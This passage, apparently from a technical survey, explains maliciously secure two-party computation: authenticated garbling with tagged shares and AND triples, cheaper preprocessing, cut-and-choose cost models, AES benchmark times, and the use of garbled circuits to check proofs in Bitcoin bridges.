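The checker's shares carry tags too, under a secret key Γ that the constructor holds. The constructor also uses Γ to make the wire labels, choosing a random label L for the masked value 0 and using L ⊕ Γ for the masked value 1. Because the labels stand for masked values, even the constructor can't tell which true bit a label on an inner wire represents.

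Using Γ for both purposes lets the parties split the output labels at no extra cost. If a row's masked output is r ⊕ t, its output label is L ⊕ (r ⊕ t)Γ. This can be rewritten as

(L ⊕ rΓ ⊕ K) ⊕ (K ⊕ tΓ),

where K is now the constructor's key for the checker's bit t. The constructor knows everything in the left bracket, and the right bracket is the tag that the checker already holds for t. So the constructor encrypts the left part and the checker XORs its own tag with it to get the label.

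### The AND gate with masks and tags

Suppose again that the constructor's answer is 0 and the checker's is 1. The preparation phase has given them these shares of the masks:

| Wire | Constructor's share | Checker's share | Mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| U, the constructor's input | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| V, the checker's input | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| W, the output | 1 | 0 | 1 |

They also need shares of the AND of the two input masks. This is 0, and each party's share of it is 1. For masked inputs 0 and 0, the masked output is that AND XORed with the mask of W. The parties XOR in the mask of U to get the entry for 0 and 1, or the mask of V to get the entry for 1 and 0. For 1 and 1 they XOR in both masks and a constant 1. Each party does this on its own shares, and the checker adds the constant:

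| Masked U | Masked V | Masked output | Constructor's share | Checker's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The run then goes as follows:

1. For each row, the constructor encrypts its share, the share's tag and its part of the output label, using the labels for the row's two masked inputs as keys. It sends the four rows.
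2. The constructor sends its share of V's mask with the tag. The checker tests the tag, finds that the mask is 0, and announces its masked input, 1. The constructor replies with V's label for 1.
3. The checker sends its share of U's mask with the tag. The constructor finds that this mask is 1, and sends its masked input, 1, with the matching label.
4. The checker decrypts the last row, tests the tag on the constructor's share, and XORs that share with its own to get a masked output of 1.
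5. The constructor sends its share of W's mask with the tag. The checker finds that the mask is 1, removes it, and gets the correct result, 0.

In a larger circuit, the checker would also use the output label from step 4 as a key for the next gate.

To make the gate output 1 in this run, the constructor would have to change its share in the last row from 1 to 0, and it can't produce the tag for 0 without guessing Δ. It could damage its part of the label instead. Wang and colleagues leave these parts untagged because a wrong label only makes the checker stop later.

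Step 2 replaces the oblivious transfers that deliver the checker's labels in Yao's protocol. The constructor can still send a garbage label, but it knows only the masked input, so the resulting failure doesn't reveal the checker's answer. This removes the need to split each input bit into many random bits. The parties also don't need to prove that they use the same inputs in every copy, because there is only one copy.

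The constructor doesn't have to send its share in each row, because the checker can work it out from the tag, which is either K or K ⊕ Δ. The constructor can also choose L so that one of the four label parts is unnecessary. A garbled AND gate then takes 3κ + 4s bits, or 544 bits with κ = 128 and s = 40.

### Why the checker can stop openly

Suppose the constructor damages both rows in which masked V is 1. The rival reaches one of them in half of all runs, whether its answer is yes or no, because V's mask is random. The constructor learns nothing new from the abort, since it sees masked V in step 2 anyway.

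At an inner gate, the constructor doesn't see the masked values, but if it damages a row, an abort may reveal which row the checker reached. The checker's random shares determine that row as much as the true bits do, so the checker reaches the damaged row with the same probability whatever its input is.

The security proof depends on this. Its simulator runs the protocol with the checker's input set to all zeros, and Wang and colleagues show that the checker stops exactly as often as it would with its real input. The simulator also simulates the preparation phase, so it has both shares of every mask and can compute the constructor's input from the masked bits. Lindell and Pinkas's 2007 simulator had to rewind the constructor to find that input. However, Wang and colleagues' proof treats the hash function that encrypts the rows as perfectly random.

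A checker that finds a wrong tag can therefore stop immediately, whereas under the majority rule or in Lindell's protocol it must hide what it found during evaluation. But stopping leaves it without a result, which Lindell's recovery computation would still give it.

### Where random checking survives

The parties need two things before they can garble: tagged shares of every mask and, for every AND gate, tagged shares of the AND of its two input masks. They get the shares of these ANDs from AND triples. A triple consists of two random bits, x and y, and their product, z = xy, each split into tagged shares.

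The parties can make triples before they know the function. To fit one to a gate with input masks a and b, they reveal d = a ⊕ x and e = b ⊕ y, which disclose nothing about the masks because x and y are random. Then

ab = de ⊕ dy ⊕ ex ⊕ z,

and each party can compute its share of the right-hand side by XORing values it already has.

Tagged bits are easy to make with oblivious transfer. The party with the key Δ offers K and K ⊕ Δ, and the other party uses its bit to choose one as the tag for that bit.

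Products take more work. If the constructor's shares are x₁ and y₁ and the checker's are x₂ and y₂, the product expands to x₁y₁ ⊕ x₂y₂ ⊕ x₁y₂ ⊕ x₂y₁. Each party can compute one of the first two terms alone, but the last two each combine a share from both parties. To share x₂y₁, the constructor picks a random bit c, encrypts c under K and encrypts c ⊕ y₁ under K ⊕ Γ. The checker's tag for x₂ is one of these two keys, so the checker decrypts c if x₂ is 0 and c ⊕ y₁ if x₂ is 1. The constructor's c and the checker's decrypted bit are then shares of x₂y₁.

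The constructor can cheat by encrypting with the wrong y₁, which makes the product wrong only if x₂ is 1. The parties test every triple for a wrong product, so they catch this cheating half the time. But if the test passes, the constructor learns that x₂ is 0. Every triple that survives is correct, but the constructor may know a secret bit of some of them. The probability that it learns bits from more than s triples is below 2^-s.

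The parties deal with these leaks by tossing coins to assign the triples to buckets and combining the triples in each bucket. To combine (x′, y′, z′) with (x″, y″, z″), they reveal d = y′ ⊕ y″ and set

x = x′ ⊕ x″, y = y′, z = z′ ⊕ z″ ⊕ dx″.

The result is a correct triple, since (x′ ⊕ x″)y′ equals x′y′ ⊕ x″(y″ ⊕ d). The new x is secret as long as x′ or x″ was, so combining all the triples in a bucket gives a secret x if at least one of them did not leak.

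The constructor must decide which triples to attack before it knows the buckets. The parties don't open any triples, but each attack exposes the constructor with probability 1/2, just as opening half of the circuits would. The bound for pooled circuits therefore applies with p = 1/2, and for buckets of three it gives about 276,000 gates as the fewest that keep the constructor's chance of success below 2^-40. Wang and colleagues calculated these minimums:

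| Bucket size | Fewest AND gates for 2^-40 |
|---|---|
| 3 | 280,000 |
| 4 | 3,100 |
| 5 | 320 |

A single AES circuit, with 6,800 AND gates, needs buckets of four. Larger computations usually use buckets of three, because by the same bound, buckets of two would require a computation of about 200 billion gates.

Wang and colleagues' method takes 5κ + 3s bits for each triple that goes into a bucket. With buckets of three, this comes to 2,280 bits per AND gate, more than four times the size of the garbled gate itself. The parties could avoid this work if they trusted a server to deal out correct triples and keep them secret. Otherwise, the preparation phase is the obvious place to save bits.

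### Smaller gates and cheaper triples

In 2018, Katz, Ranellucci, Rosulek and Wang reduced the size of the garbled gate by adapting "half-gates", a semi-honest garbling method that uses two ciphertexts per AND gate instead of four. As Heath explains, the method rests on the identity

xy = (x ⊕ α)y ⊕ (y ⊕ β)α ⊕ αβ,

where x and y are the true values on the input wires, and α and β are their masks. The checker sees the masked values x ⊕ α and y ⊕ β, so it knows one factor in each of the first two products. An AND with one input known to the checker needs only one ciphertext. If the known input is 0, the output is 0 and both parties can derive its label without help. If it is 1, the output equals the other input, and the ciphertext lets the checker convert that input's label into the output label.

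The constructor picks α and β in the semi-honest version, but in the authenticated version neither party knows them, and αβ comes from a prepared triple. The parties can check any number of tags by comparing a single hash of all of them instead of sending each tag. *Authenticated Garbling from Simple Correlations* (Dittmer, Ishai and colleagues) reports that the 2018 protocol sends 2κ + 2 bits per AND gate after the preparation, two more than semi-honest half-gates.

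The preparation still added a lot of communication. Dittmer and colleagues put the total, including preparation, at 7.75 to 9.7 times the size of a half-gates circuit, depending on the version, compared with 11 times for the 2017 protocol. They attribute most of the communication that doesn't depend on the circuit to making triples by cut-and-choose.

A 2022 protocol replaced this step with pseudorandom correlation generators. The parties first run a short protocol that gives each of them a small seed. Each party then expands its seed, without further communication, into a long list of random values correlated with the other party's list. One kind of generator produces values that satisfy v = aβ + c, where one party holds a and c and the other holds β and v. A bit and its tag satisfy the same relation, so the parties can get millions of tagged bits with almost no communication.

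Security now also depends on the learning parity with noise assumption, under which nobody can efficiently tell XORs of secret bits from random bits if a few of the XORs are flipped at random.

Generators for triples exist too, but the efficient ones produce triples of large field elements, while garbling needs triples of single bits. If a generator could supply bit triples directly, the preparation would take only two bits per gate. Dittmer and colleagues found two ways to convert what generators could supply:

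- One protocol derives the bit triples from large-field triples. It sends the least data of their protocols, but generating large-field triples takes about 200 times as long as generating tagged values.
- The other uses only tagged values and compresses the checker's masks. A constructor that never sees the masked values can only guess them by damaging rows, and each guess exposes it half of the time. It can't safely make more than about s guesses, so the masks only have to look random in small groups. The checker can derive all the masks for a million gates from about 800 random bits.

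They also built a protocol that, like the one by Afshar and colleagues, uses one message in each direction. It sends as much data as eight half-gates circuits, compared with 40 for the earlier protocol.

Compressed masks don't work with the 2018 version of half-gates, because in that version the constructor learns the masked values. The compressed protocol therefore needs a larger garbled gate of 2κ + 3s bits. *Actively Secure Half-Gates with Minimum Overhead under Duplex Networks* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2023) removes most of this overhead with two techniques.

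Tagging a bit b under both parties' keys at once reduces the communication needed to make triples. Each party holds a string, and the XOR of the two strings is the product of b, Γ and Δ in a finite field. Neither party can change b alone, and both can check it. The one-way communication for preparing an AND gate falls from 5s + 1 bits, or 201 when s = 40, to two.

To keep the garbled gates small, each party garbles a circuit for the other, and the parties compare the results. Comparing the value on every wire prevents the one-bit leak in Mohassel and Franklin's similar protocol.

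Cui and colleagues' second protocol uses only one garbled circuit and checks the values of all its gates together, which takes about s bits per gate.

### Bits per AND gate

The table gives Cui and colleagues' comparison of communication per AND gate for κ = 128 and s = 40. The one-way figure includes only the messages from the party that sends more, and the two-way figure includes both parties' messages. The multiples are relative to semi-honest half-gates.

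| Protocol | One-way bits | Two-way bits |
|---|---|---|
| Half-gates, semi-honest | 2κ = 256 | 2κ = 256 |
| Katz and others, 2018, with a generator for tagged bits | 5κ + 7 = 647 (2.53×) | 8κ + 14 = 1,038 (4.05×) |
| Dittmer and colleagues, compressed masks | 2κ + 8s + 1 = 577 (2.25×) | 2κ + 8s + 5 = 581 (2.27×) |
| Dittmer and colleagues, large-field triples | 2κ + 2s + 2 = 338 (1.32×) | 2κ + 4s + 2 = 418 (1.63×) |
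| Cui and colleagues, a circuit from each party | 2κ + 5 = 261 (1.02×) | 4κ + 10 = 522 (2.04×) |
| Cui and colleagues, one circuit | 2κ + s + 3 = 299 (1.17×) | 2κ + s + 4 = 300 (1.17×) |

The row for the 2018 protocol assumes buckets of three. All the figures exclude the generators' setup, whose communication grows more slowly than the circuit.

Which column matters depends on the network. Most wired connections carry data in both directions at once, so two circuits sent in opposite directions take about as long as one, and the 2% overhead is the relevant figure. Most wireless connections share their capacity between the two directions, so the protocol with one circuit is the better choice.

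However, half-gates is no longer the smallest semi-honest method. Rosulek and Roy's *Three Halves Make a Whole?* reduced the size of an AND gate to 1.5κ + 5 bits, or 197 bits, and 261 bits is about a third more than that. As of 2023, Cui and colleagues knew of no authenticated version of this smaller method.

### Beyond AND gates

Later work reduces communication by changing what the parties garble. Multiplying two 32-bit numbers by the school method starts with 1,024 single-bit products, one for each pair of bits. Semi-honest parties can garble these products together as a "tensor gate", whose size grows with the total length of the two inputs rather than the number of pairs. *Authenticated Garbling with Tensor Gates* (Khambhati, Vural and colleagues, 2025; ACM CCS 2026) extends this technique to malicious parties.

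One of the two protocols produces garbled circuits of the same size as the semi-honest method, so all its overhead is in the preparation. The preparation needs only a small number of ordinary oblivious transfers and a hash function whose outputs still look random when a secret such as Γ is mixed into both its inputs and its outputs. The other protocol keeps total communication low by compressing its preparation, as the correlation generators do.

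Tensor gates work only on short inputs, so the parties divide a long multiplication into many small ones. This limits the saving to a factor that grows with the logarithm of κ. Khambhati and colleagues report that tensor gates still reduce communication and running time for integer and matrix multiplication.

Encryption that allows computation on encrypted data can save far more communication. *BitGC*, by Liu, Wang and colleagues, gives a semi-honest scheme in which the constructor sends an encrypted seed, which expands into encryptions of many pseudorandom bits, and then only one further bit per gate. *Authenticated BitGC for Actively Secure Rate-One 2PC* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) makes the scheme secure against malicious parties. Each party holds only a share of the secret that relates the two labels of every wire, so neither can forge labels alone, and the ciphertexts serve as commitments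 for checking each gate.

Authentication adds at most one bit per gate, for a total of two. For circuits arranged in layers, the number of added bits grows more slowly than the number of gates, according to the abstract of a talk on both papers, MIT CSAIL's *(Authenticated) BitGC for (Active) Rate-One 2PC*.

These totals count every gate, while the figures for half-gates count only AND gates. Even so, two bits is less than 1% of 261. This saving requires the parties to expand the seed under encryption and rely on stronger assumptions. The scheme assumes that ring learning with errors, a problem about noisy equations between polynomials, is hard, and that the encryption remains secure when the encrypted messages depend on its own secret key. Ordinary definitions of secure encryption don't guarantee the second assumption.

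## Which method costs least: copies, bytes and running time

In practice, a copy that the checker evaluates can take thousands of times as many bytes to send as one that it opens, but most comparisons of these protocols count every circuit equally. The constructor must send an evaluation copy in full. For a check copy, it can commit to the garbled circuit with a short hash before the draw and send only the random seed afterwards.

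An evaluation copy of the AES circuit takes about 218 kilobytes. Zhu and colleagues count only 48 bytes for a check copy, enough for a 256-bit hash and a 128-bit seed. One evaluation copy therefore uses as much bandwidth as 4,533 check copies. This ratio, r, grows with the circuit because the hash and the seed stay the same length. A circuit that sorts a million 32-bit numbers has 6.3 billion AND gates, which gives a ratio of 4.2 billion.

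With hashes and seeds, the parties only have to transmit the evaluation copies, so they can send less data by building more copies and evaluating fewer of them. De Viti and colleagues still describe cut-and-choose as requiring the parties to transmit every copy.

### Choosing how many copies to evaluate

Zhu and colleagues treat the choice as a game. The constructor decides how many copies to spoil, b, and the checker decides how many to evaluate, e. The total number of copies, n, is public. The checker may pick e at random, and x_i is the probability that it evaluates i copies. If a check copy costs 1 and an evaluation copy costs r, the expected cost is

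n + (r − 1) · (x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃ + … + n·x_n).

The checker wants to minimize resource use while keeping the constructor's chance of winning below a target ε, whatever b the constructor chooses. Resource use and the constructor's chances are all sums of the x_i multiplied by known numbers, so this is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly.

The program is simplest when one correct evaluation copy is enough. The constructor then wins only if it spoils every evaluation copy and no check copy. The checker must happen to evaluate exactly b copies, which has probability x_b, and they must be the b copies that the constructor spoiled, out of C(n, b) equally likely sets. The requirement is therefore

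x_b / C(n, b) < ε for every b.

This puts a ceiling of ε · C(n, i) on each x_i. Evaluating fewer copies is cheaper, so the checker gives 0 copies the highest probability allowed, then does the same for 1, 2 and so on until the probabilities add up to 1. With ten copies and a target of 1%, the result is:

| Copies evaluated | Possible sets | Ceiling | Probability used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1% | 1% |
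| 1 | 10 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 45 | 45% | 45% |
| 3 | 120 | 120% | 44% |

The checker evaluates 2.32 copies on average. If it always evaluated the same number, it would need three, because a constructor that knew the number was two could guess the right pair with probability 1/45. A random number forces the constructor to guess how many copies to spoil as well as which ones. This works only if the constructor commits to all the circuits before it learns the number. If it found out early that the checker would evaluate one copy, its chance of guessing the right one would rise to 1/10.

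In 1% of these runs, the checker opens everything and has nothing left to evaluate. With a target of 2^-40, this happens about once in a trillion runs, so Zhu and colleagues allow it, whereas Lindell excluded it.

Lindell's coin tosses are the special case in which every x_i equals its ceiling. With 40 copies and a target of 2^-40, the checker cannot favour evaluating small numbers of copies. Building more copies raises the ceilings. At r = 100, the best strategy is to build 180 copies and evaluate seven of them in 95.9% of runs, six in about 4%, and fewer in the rest. Its expected cost is 869 units, 57% less than the 2,020 units for 40 copies and coin tosses. At r = 10, the best strategy is to build 65 copies and usually evaluate 11, which saves 26.4%.

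Nearly all of this saving comes from opening a larger share of the copies. A checker that always evaluates seven copies needs 181 copies in all, for a total of 874 units, less than 1% above the optimum. At r = 10, fixing the number evaluated adds less than 3%. A protocol that can't hide this number is therefore only slightly less efficient at these security levels.

### The same game under the other rules

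Under the majority rule, the constructor needs at least half of the evaluation copies to be bad. The same b can therefore win against several values of e, and the requirement has to add them up. For every b,

the sum of x_i · C(n − b, i − b) / C(n, i), for i from b to 2b (or to n, if that is smaller), must stay below ε.

At r = 100, the best strategy builds 514 copies and evaluates 13 of them in 94.7% of runs. Zhu and colleagues report a 65.3% saving over earlier majority protocols. The checker always evaluates an odd number of copies because ties count as wins for the constructor. For example, the constructor needs six bad copies to win whether the checker evaluates 11 or 12, but all six are less likely to go unopened if the checker evaluates only 11, which also takes less work.

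This strategy uses about 1,790 units, roughly twice as many as requiring one correct copy. The majority rule seemed to need about three times as much when measured by the number of circuits.

When the parties pool circuits across many runs, they can open a larger share and use smaller buckets. For 1,024 runs, by Lindell and Riva's figures, they can either build 7.06 circuits per run and evaluate six, or build 40 and evaluate four. The first option uses far fewer circuits, but the second uses 27% fewer resources overall if evaluating a circuit takes 100 times the resources of checking one (r = 100). Zhu and colleagues report savings of 20% to 80% for pooled circuits and find that randomising the bucket size saves almost nothing more.

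Many protocols need only small changes to open a random number of copies. If the parties already toss coins to choose the check copies, the same tosses can also determine how many to open. Lindell and Pinkas's 2011 protocol would first need the change that Lindell later made to its oblivious transfer. Afshar and colleagues' protocol would need further messages, because the constructor must know which copies will be evaluated before it can send only those.

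### From bytes to seconds

For AES at r = 4,533, the one-correct-copy requirement leads to the extreme strategy of making 2,268 copies and evaluating only four. The circuits then take about 1 megabyte, compared with 4.4 megabytes for the 20 copies that coin tosses would select for evaluation on average. But each party must garble 2,268 circuits. *Faster Secure Two-Party Computation in the Single-Execution Setting* (Wang, Malozemoff and Katz, 2017) reports a speed of 20 million AND gates per second. At that speed, the garbling takes almost 0.8 seconds, whereas the paper's whole protocol takes 0.065 seconds over a fast network.

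The ratio therefore has to reflect whatever limits the parties. Zhu and colleagues recommend measuring it before each deployment, and did so in running time for a circuit with 31 million AND gates. They used two small Amazon servers with 2.9 GHz Intel processors and a target of 2^-40:

| Network | Ratio r in time | Speed-up, majority rule | Speed-up, one correct copy | Speed-up, pooled circuits |
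|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Gbps | 1.37 | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| 100 Mbps | 4.22 | 26% | 13% | 14% |
| 10 Mbps | 29.9 | 106% | 76% | 41% |

Checking a copy took 13.9 seconds on every network because it requires sending almost no data. Sending and evaluating a copy took 24.1 seconds on the fastest network and 818 seconds on the slowest. To avoid storing all the circuits, the constructor garbles each one twice, once to compute its hash and once to open or send it. This makes the ratio in the table lower than these times suggest.

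Counting circuits is therefore nearly accurate on a fast local network but badly wrong on a home connection. The hash function also limited the speed of checking in these tests, so a faster one would raise the ratio.

### AES from 18 minutes to 65 milliseconds

Researchers usually compare implementations by how long they take to encrypt one 128-bit block with AES, where one party supplies the key and the other the block. *Secure Two-Party Computation is Practical* (Pinkas, Schneider and colleagues, 2009) reported 1,114 seconds, the baseline for most later comparisons. In 2011, shelat and Shen reduced this to 192 seconds. Kreuter, shelat and Shen then spread the work over 256 processors per party, while Frederiksen and Nielsen, later joined by Jakobsen, used graphics cards.

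Wang, Malozemoff and Katz collected the times for a single run:

| Implementation | Cheating probability | Time for AES |
|---|---|---|
| Pinkas and colleagues, 2009 | 2^-40 | 1,114 s |
| shelat and Shen, 2011 | 2^-40 | 192 s |
| Kreuter, shelat and Shen, 2012 (256 processors per party) | 2^-80 | 1.4 s |
| Frederiksen and Nielsen, 2013 (graphics card) | 2^-39 | 1.08 s |
| Frederiksen, Jakobsen and Nielsen, 2014 (graphics card) | 2^-40 | 0.455 s |
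| Lindell and Riva, 2015 (rerun on one thread) | 2^-40 | 1.442 s |
| Wang, Malozemoff and Katz, 2017 (one thread) | 2^-40 | 0.065 s |

Only the times in the last two rows come from the same hardware, a pair of Amazon c4.2xlarge servers with a 2.32 Gbps connection and a delay of less than a millisecond. The other times come from the original papers, which used different machines and networks.

From the first row to the last, the running time fell by a factor of about 17,000. The number of copies fell from 160 to 40, which explains a factor of four. Better garbling at most halved the size of an AND gate. That leaves a factor of about 2,000 for faster processors, hardware instructions for encryption, faster oblivious transfer and more efficient consistency checks, and the published times don't show how much each contributed.

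The 22-fold gain over Lindell and Riva's program comes from the protocol and its programming, because both programs ran on the same machines and used 40 copies of the main circuit. Lindell and Riva's program also needed 132 small circuits to recover a cheater's input. Wang, Malozemoff and Katz replaced these with a short exchange. If the checker holds conflicting outputs, the exchange gives it the seed of an evaluation copy, and it can work out the constructor's input from that seed and earlier messages.

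Earlier protocols made the constructor use the same input in every evaluation copy. The new consistency check only requires the input that the checker would recover to match the input in one correct evaluation copy, because that copy either confirms the common output or exposes a conflict. For a 128-bit input, the new check takes 10,240 commitments, whereas the 2009 implementation needed at least 3.3 million.

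Even operations that researchers treat as free can take time, such as the XORs that recombine the checker's input after it is split to defend against selective failure. Wang, Malozemoff and Katz found that these XORs alone took more than three seconds for a 4,096-bit input. They removed most of that work by dividing the input into small blocks and protecting each block separately.

Their timing formula predicts about 60 of the 65 milliseconds: 23 for setting up the oblivious transfers, 30 for the gates, and 7.5 for the inputs and outputs. Each gate takes 4.4 microseconds, which is the time needed to send 40 garbled copies of it at 2.32 Gbps. A faster processor would therefore not speed up this part, but sending only the evaluation copies would.

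The garbled circuits' share of the data sent depends on the function. When the parties add two 128-bit numbers, it is only 9%. For a 1,024-bit modular exponentiation, an operation used in public-key encryption, the circuit has 4.3 billion AND gates, and its 40 copies account for nearly all of the 5.5 terabytes sent. That run takes 5.3 hours.

### Authenticated garbling on the same machines

Wang (2018), in *A New Paradigm for Practical Maliciously Secure Multi-Party Computation*, compared three of the approaches on larger Amazon c4.8xlarge servers, again with a target of 2^-40. The fast network ran at 10 Gbps with a delay under a millisecond. The slow one connected Virginia and Ireland at about 224 Mbps per thread, with a round trip of about 75 milliseconds. The table gives total times in milliseconds. The whole-circuit protocol is from Wang, Malozemoff and Katz (2017), and the gate-level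 protocol is Nielsen, Schneider and Trifiletti's LEGO implementation.

| Function (AND gates) | Network | Whole circuits | Gate-level | Authenticated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AES (6,800) | Fast | 42 | 104 | 17 |
| AES (6,800) | Transatlantic | 841 | 2,062 | 1,359 |
| SHA-1 (37,300) | Fast | 180 | – | 66 |
| SHA-1 (37,300) | Transatlantic | 1,886 | – | 1,969 |
| SHA-256 (90,825) | Fast | 434 | 654 | 157 |
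| SHA-256 (90,825) | Transatlantic | 3,511 | 3,182 | 2,376 |

These times leave out the first oblivious transfers, which take about 20 milliseconds on the fast network and 240 on the slow one. Leaving them out accounts for most of the whole-circuit protocol's apparent improvement from 65 to 42 milliseconds.

In the transatlantic tests, opening whole circuits took less total time than authenticated garbling for AES and SHA-1. This contradicts Wang's conclusion that authenticated garbling beats the earlier protocols in both total and online time. Authenticated garbling was probably slower here because preparing the authenticated triples takes more rounds of messages, and each round trip takes 75 milliseconds however small the circuit is. For the larger SHA-256 circuit, sending 40 copies takes longer than the extra rounds.

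The lead on the fast network may also be partly due to parallel programming. Wang's program prepares triples on several threads, while the whole-circuit program ran on a single thread in its original tests. Network speed can also distort comparisons. The whole-circuit protocol took 53.7 seconds to sort 4,096 32-bit numbers in 2017, and authenticated garbling took 13.6 seconds a year later, about a quarter of the time but on a network about four times as fast.

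Authenticated garbling has a clearer advantage once the inputs arrive. If the parties finish the preparation beforehand, AES takes 0.93 milliseconds on the fast network, compared with 14 for whole circuits and 1.46 for the gate-level protocol.

For repeated runs, *Faster Malicious 2-party Secure Computation with Online/Offline Dual Execution* (Rindal and Rosulek, 2016) was the strongest competitor to authenticated garbling. In its protocol, each party garbles circuits for the other, and the parties pool the checks. In Wang's comparison on the fast network, this protocol took 6.4 milliseconds per AES run over 1,024 runs, and authenticated garbling took 6.66. Over 32 runs, it took 46.7 milliseconds per run, and authenticated garbling took 10.5. The 6.4-millisecond figure does not show the 5.2-second wait before the first run, while the parties prepare all 1,024.

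### Where each method wins

The majority rule is the best candidate for functions with very long outputs, because its overhead doesn't grow with the output length. In Wang, Malozemoff and Katz's protocol, each output bit adds about 20 microseconds on a fast network, so a million bits add about 20 seconds. The majority rule can also be the best choice when the circuit is so small that recovering a cheater's input would take more work than the extra copies. For most other functions, the extra evaluation copies make it the least efficient method.

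Requiring one correct copy is the fastest method for a single run of a small circuit between distant parties, as the transatlantic times for AES and SHA-1 show. It could be even faster on slow connections if the checker opened a larger share of the copies. When seven of 180 copies are evaluated, the garbled circuits take seven times as much data as in the semi-honest protocol, which is less than in either of the first two versions of authenticated garbling. Correlation generators have since reduced the overhead of authenticated garbling to below 20% for large circuits. Cut-and-choose can't get that low, because even the strategy with 2,268 copies has to send four whole circuits.

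Pooling whole circuits is competitive when the parties run one function about a thousand times or more, know it in advance and have a fast network. The gate-level protocol never has the lowest total in these measurements, although it beats pooling whole circuits for SHA-256 across the Atlantic. Authenticated garbling performs best for large circuits, for short series of runs, and when the parties need an answer soon after their inputs arrive.

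The comparison is closest for small single runs over long distances and for long series of runs over fast networks. The measurements for both predate correlation generators, and the programs didn't all use their machines in the same way. A fair test would give every program the same number of threads, include all setup, vary bandwidth and delay separately, and choose the number of copies from a measured r.

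De Viti and colleagues provide a model for such a test. They ran 25 protocols on one cluster, with one core per machine, and capped the bandwidth at between 1 and 20 Gbps in some experiments. At low bandwidth, Yao's semi-honest protocol became slower than a three-party protocol that withstands a malicious minority, so bandwidth alone can change which protocol is faster. Their benchmark includes neither cut-and-choose nor authenticated garbling. Adding both and testing with network delays as long as a transatlantic round trip would settle the two close cases.

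## Where whole circuits are still opened: checking proofs for Bitcoin

For large circuits in ordinary two-party computation, authenticated garbling requires sending little more than one garbled circuit, while cut-and-choose requires sending several. Yet since 2025, designers of Bitcoin bridges have gone back to garbling many whole circuits and opening most of them. A bridge locks bitcoin on the Bitcoin blockchain and issues a matching token on another blockchain, such as Ethereum. To get the locked bitcoin back, someone has to prove to the Bitcoin network that, for example, the holder gave up the token or repaid a loan on the other chain.

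The natural evidence is a succinct proof, or SNARK, a short string showing that a long computation gave a certain result. An ordinary program can check it in a fraction of a second, but Bitcoin's scripting language is too limited to do this practically. *BABE* (Garg, Kolonelos and colleagues, 2026) reports that a script able to check one proof takes about 900 megabytes. That would fill 225 blocks, which is more than a day and a half of Bitcoin's full capacity, and the parties would have to post the script again for every proof.

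An earlier system, BitVM2, accepts a claim unless somebody objects. The prover, who wants to withdraw, posts the intermediate results of the check, and a challenger can show on the chain that one step is wrong. In a test on the live network, a dispute took up 5.4 megabytes and cost more than $14,000 in fees. Somebody has to lock up enough money in advance to cover those fees, which keeps smaller operators out.

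### A secret that stops the withdrawal

Garbled circuits move the check off the chain. The prover is the constructor and the challenger is the checker:

1. Before anyone locks bitcoin, the prover draws a secret and publishes its hash. It garbles a circuit that checks proofs and outputs the secret only if the proof is invalid.
2. To withdraw, the prover posts its proof on Bitcoin, with one input label for each bit.
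3. The challenger runs the circuit on those labels. If the proof is invalid, it obtains the secret and posts it.
4. Bitcoin hashes the posted secret and compares the result with the published hash. If they match, the withdrawal fails and the challenger can claim the prover's deposit. If nobody posts the secret before a deadline, the prover gets the bitcoin.

Bitcoin can check the labels in step 2 because they also serve as a signature. In a Lamport signature, the signer draws two random strings for each bit of a message, publishes the hashes of both, and signs by revealing the string that matches the bit. The input labels of a garbled circuit come in the same kind of pairs, so when the prover signs its proof, it reveals exactly the labels the challenger needs.

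Woll, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *BitVM3*, put the total on-chain cost at about $9, including $0.20 for the challenge, compared with about $16,000 for a BitVM2 dispute. Garg and colleagues arrive at $37.65 and $14,211. Part of their 376-fold gap comes from assuming a fee rate five times as high for BitVM2, because most miners don't accept its oversized transactions without a special arrangement. At equal rates, the gap would be about 75-fold.

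### Why the designers open whole circuits

The prover could cheat by garbling a circuit that never reveals the secret. *SoK: BitVM with Succinct On-Chain Cost* (Chen, 2025) sorts the defences into three kinds: cut-and-choose, zero-knowledge proofs of correct garbling, and fraud proofs that a challenger posts on Bitcoin. It does not include authenticated garbling.

The likely reason is that authentication prevents a wrong result but not a missing one. In a bridge, a challenger without a result can't post the secret, so the deadline passes and the prover takes the bitcoin. A dishonest prover could therefore profit from damaging the circuit even if the challenger notices. Opening whole circuits assures the challenger, before the money is locked, that it will be able to obtain the secret later.

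Either party may also refuse to reply after that point, so any reply that matters has to go through the chain, with a deadline and a fee.

Some of the usual difficulties with cut-and-choose don't arise here, because the proof is public and the challenger has no private input. The prover has no oblivious transfer to tamper with and learns nothing from the challenger's reaction, so a challenger that gets conflicting outputs can act on them openly.

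The challenger also needs only one correct unopened copy. It can recognise the secret by its hash, so it tries every copy it kept and ignores the bad outputs, without a vote or a recovery computation. An honest prover faces no added risk, since none of its copies reveals the secret for a valid proof. To cheat successfully, a dishonest prover must spoil exactly the copies that stay closed, which happens with probability 1/C(n, e) when the challenger keeps e of n copies.

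This probability has to be very small because a prover that gets caught can try again with another challenger. The inspection takes place before either party has locked any bitcoin, so the prover loses only the time it spent garbling.

Designers first tried to avoid both many copies of the circuit and proofs that take heavy computation. The name BitVM3 originally belonged to a scheme that garbled gates with RSA, a public-key method based on the difficulty of factoring. The forum post *Garbled circuits and BitVM3* described the scheme's main advantage as letting the challenger check the circuit in plain form before the prover garbled it. An earlier proposal, Delbrag, had needed either computationally heavy proofs of correctness or 200-kilobyte scripts for disputes.

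Futoransky, Larotonda and Barbara (2025) showed in *A note on the security of the BitVM3 garbling scheme* that the scheme lacked authenticity, the property that a party can obtain only the output label its input leads to. Without authenticity, a challenger might extract the secret from a valid proof and take an honest prover's deposit. Alpen Labs, in *A Note on BitVM3 RSA Garbling*, also judged the scheme likely broken for any circuit in which one gate feeds several others. Later work under the name BitVM3 uses conventional garbling instead, but the prover must still show that it garbled the circuit correctly.

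The usual circuit checks Groth16 proofs, a widely used kind of SNARK, and has about 10 billion gates. Garg and colleagues say it is infeasible to prove in zero knowledge that this circuit was garbled correctly. Alpen Labs' *verifiable-garbling*, a program that produces such proofs, handles circuits of up to 45 million gates, less than 0.5% of that size.

### Labels on a polynomial

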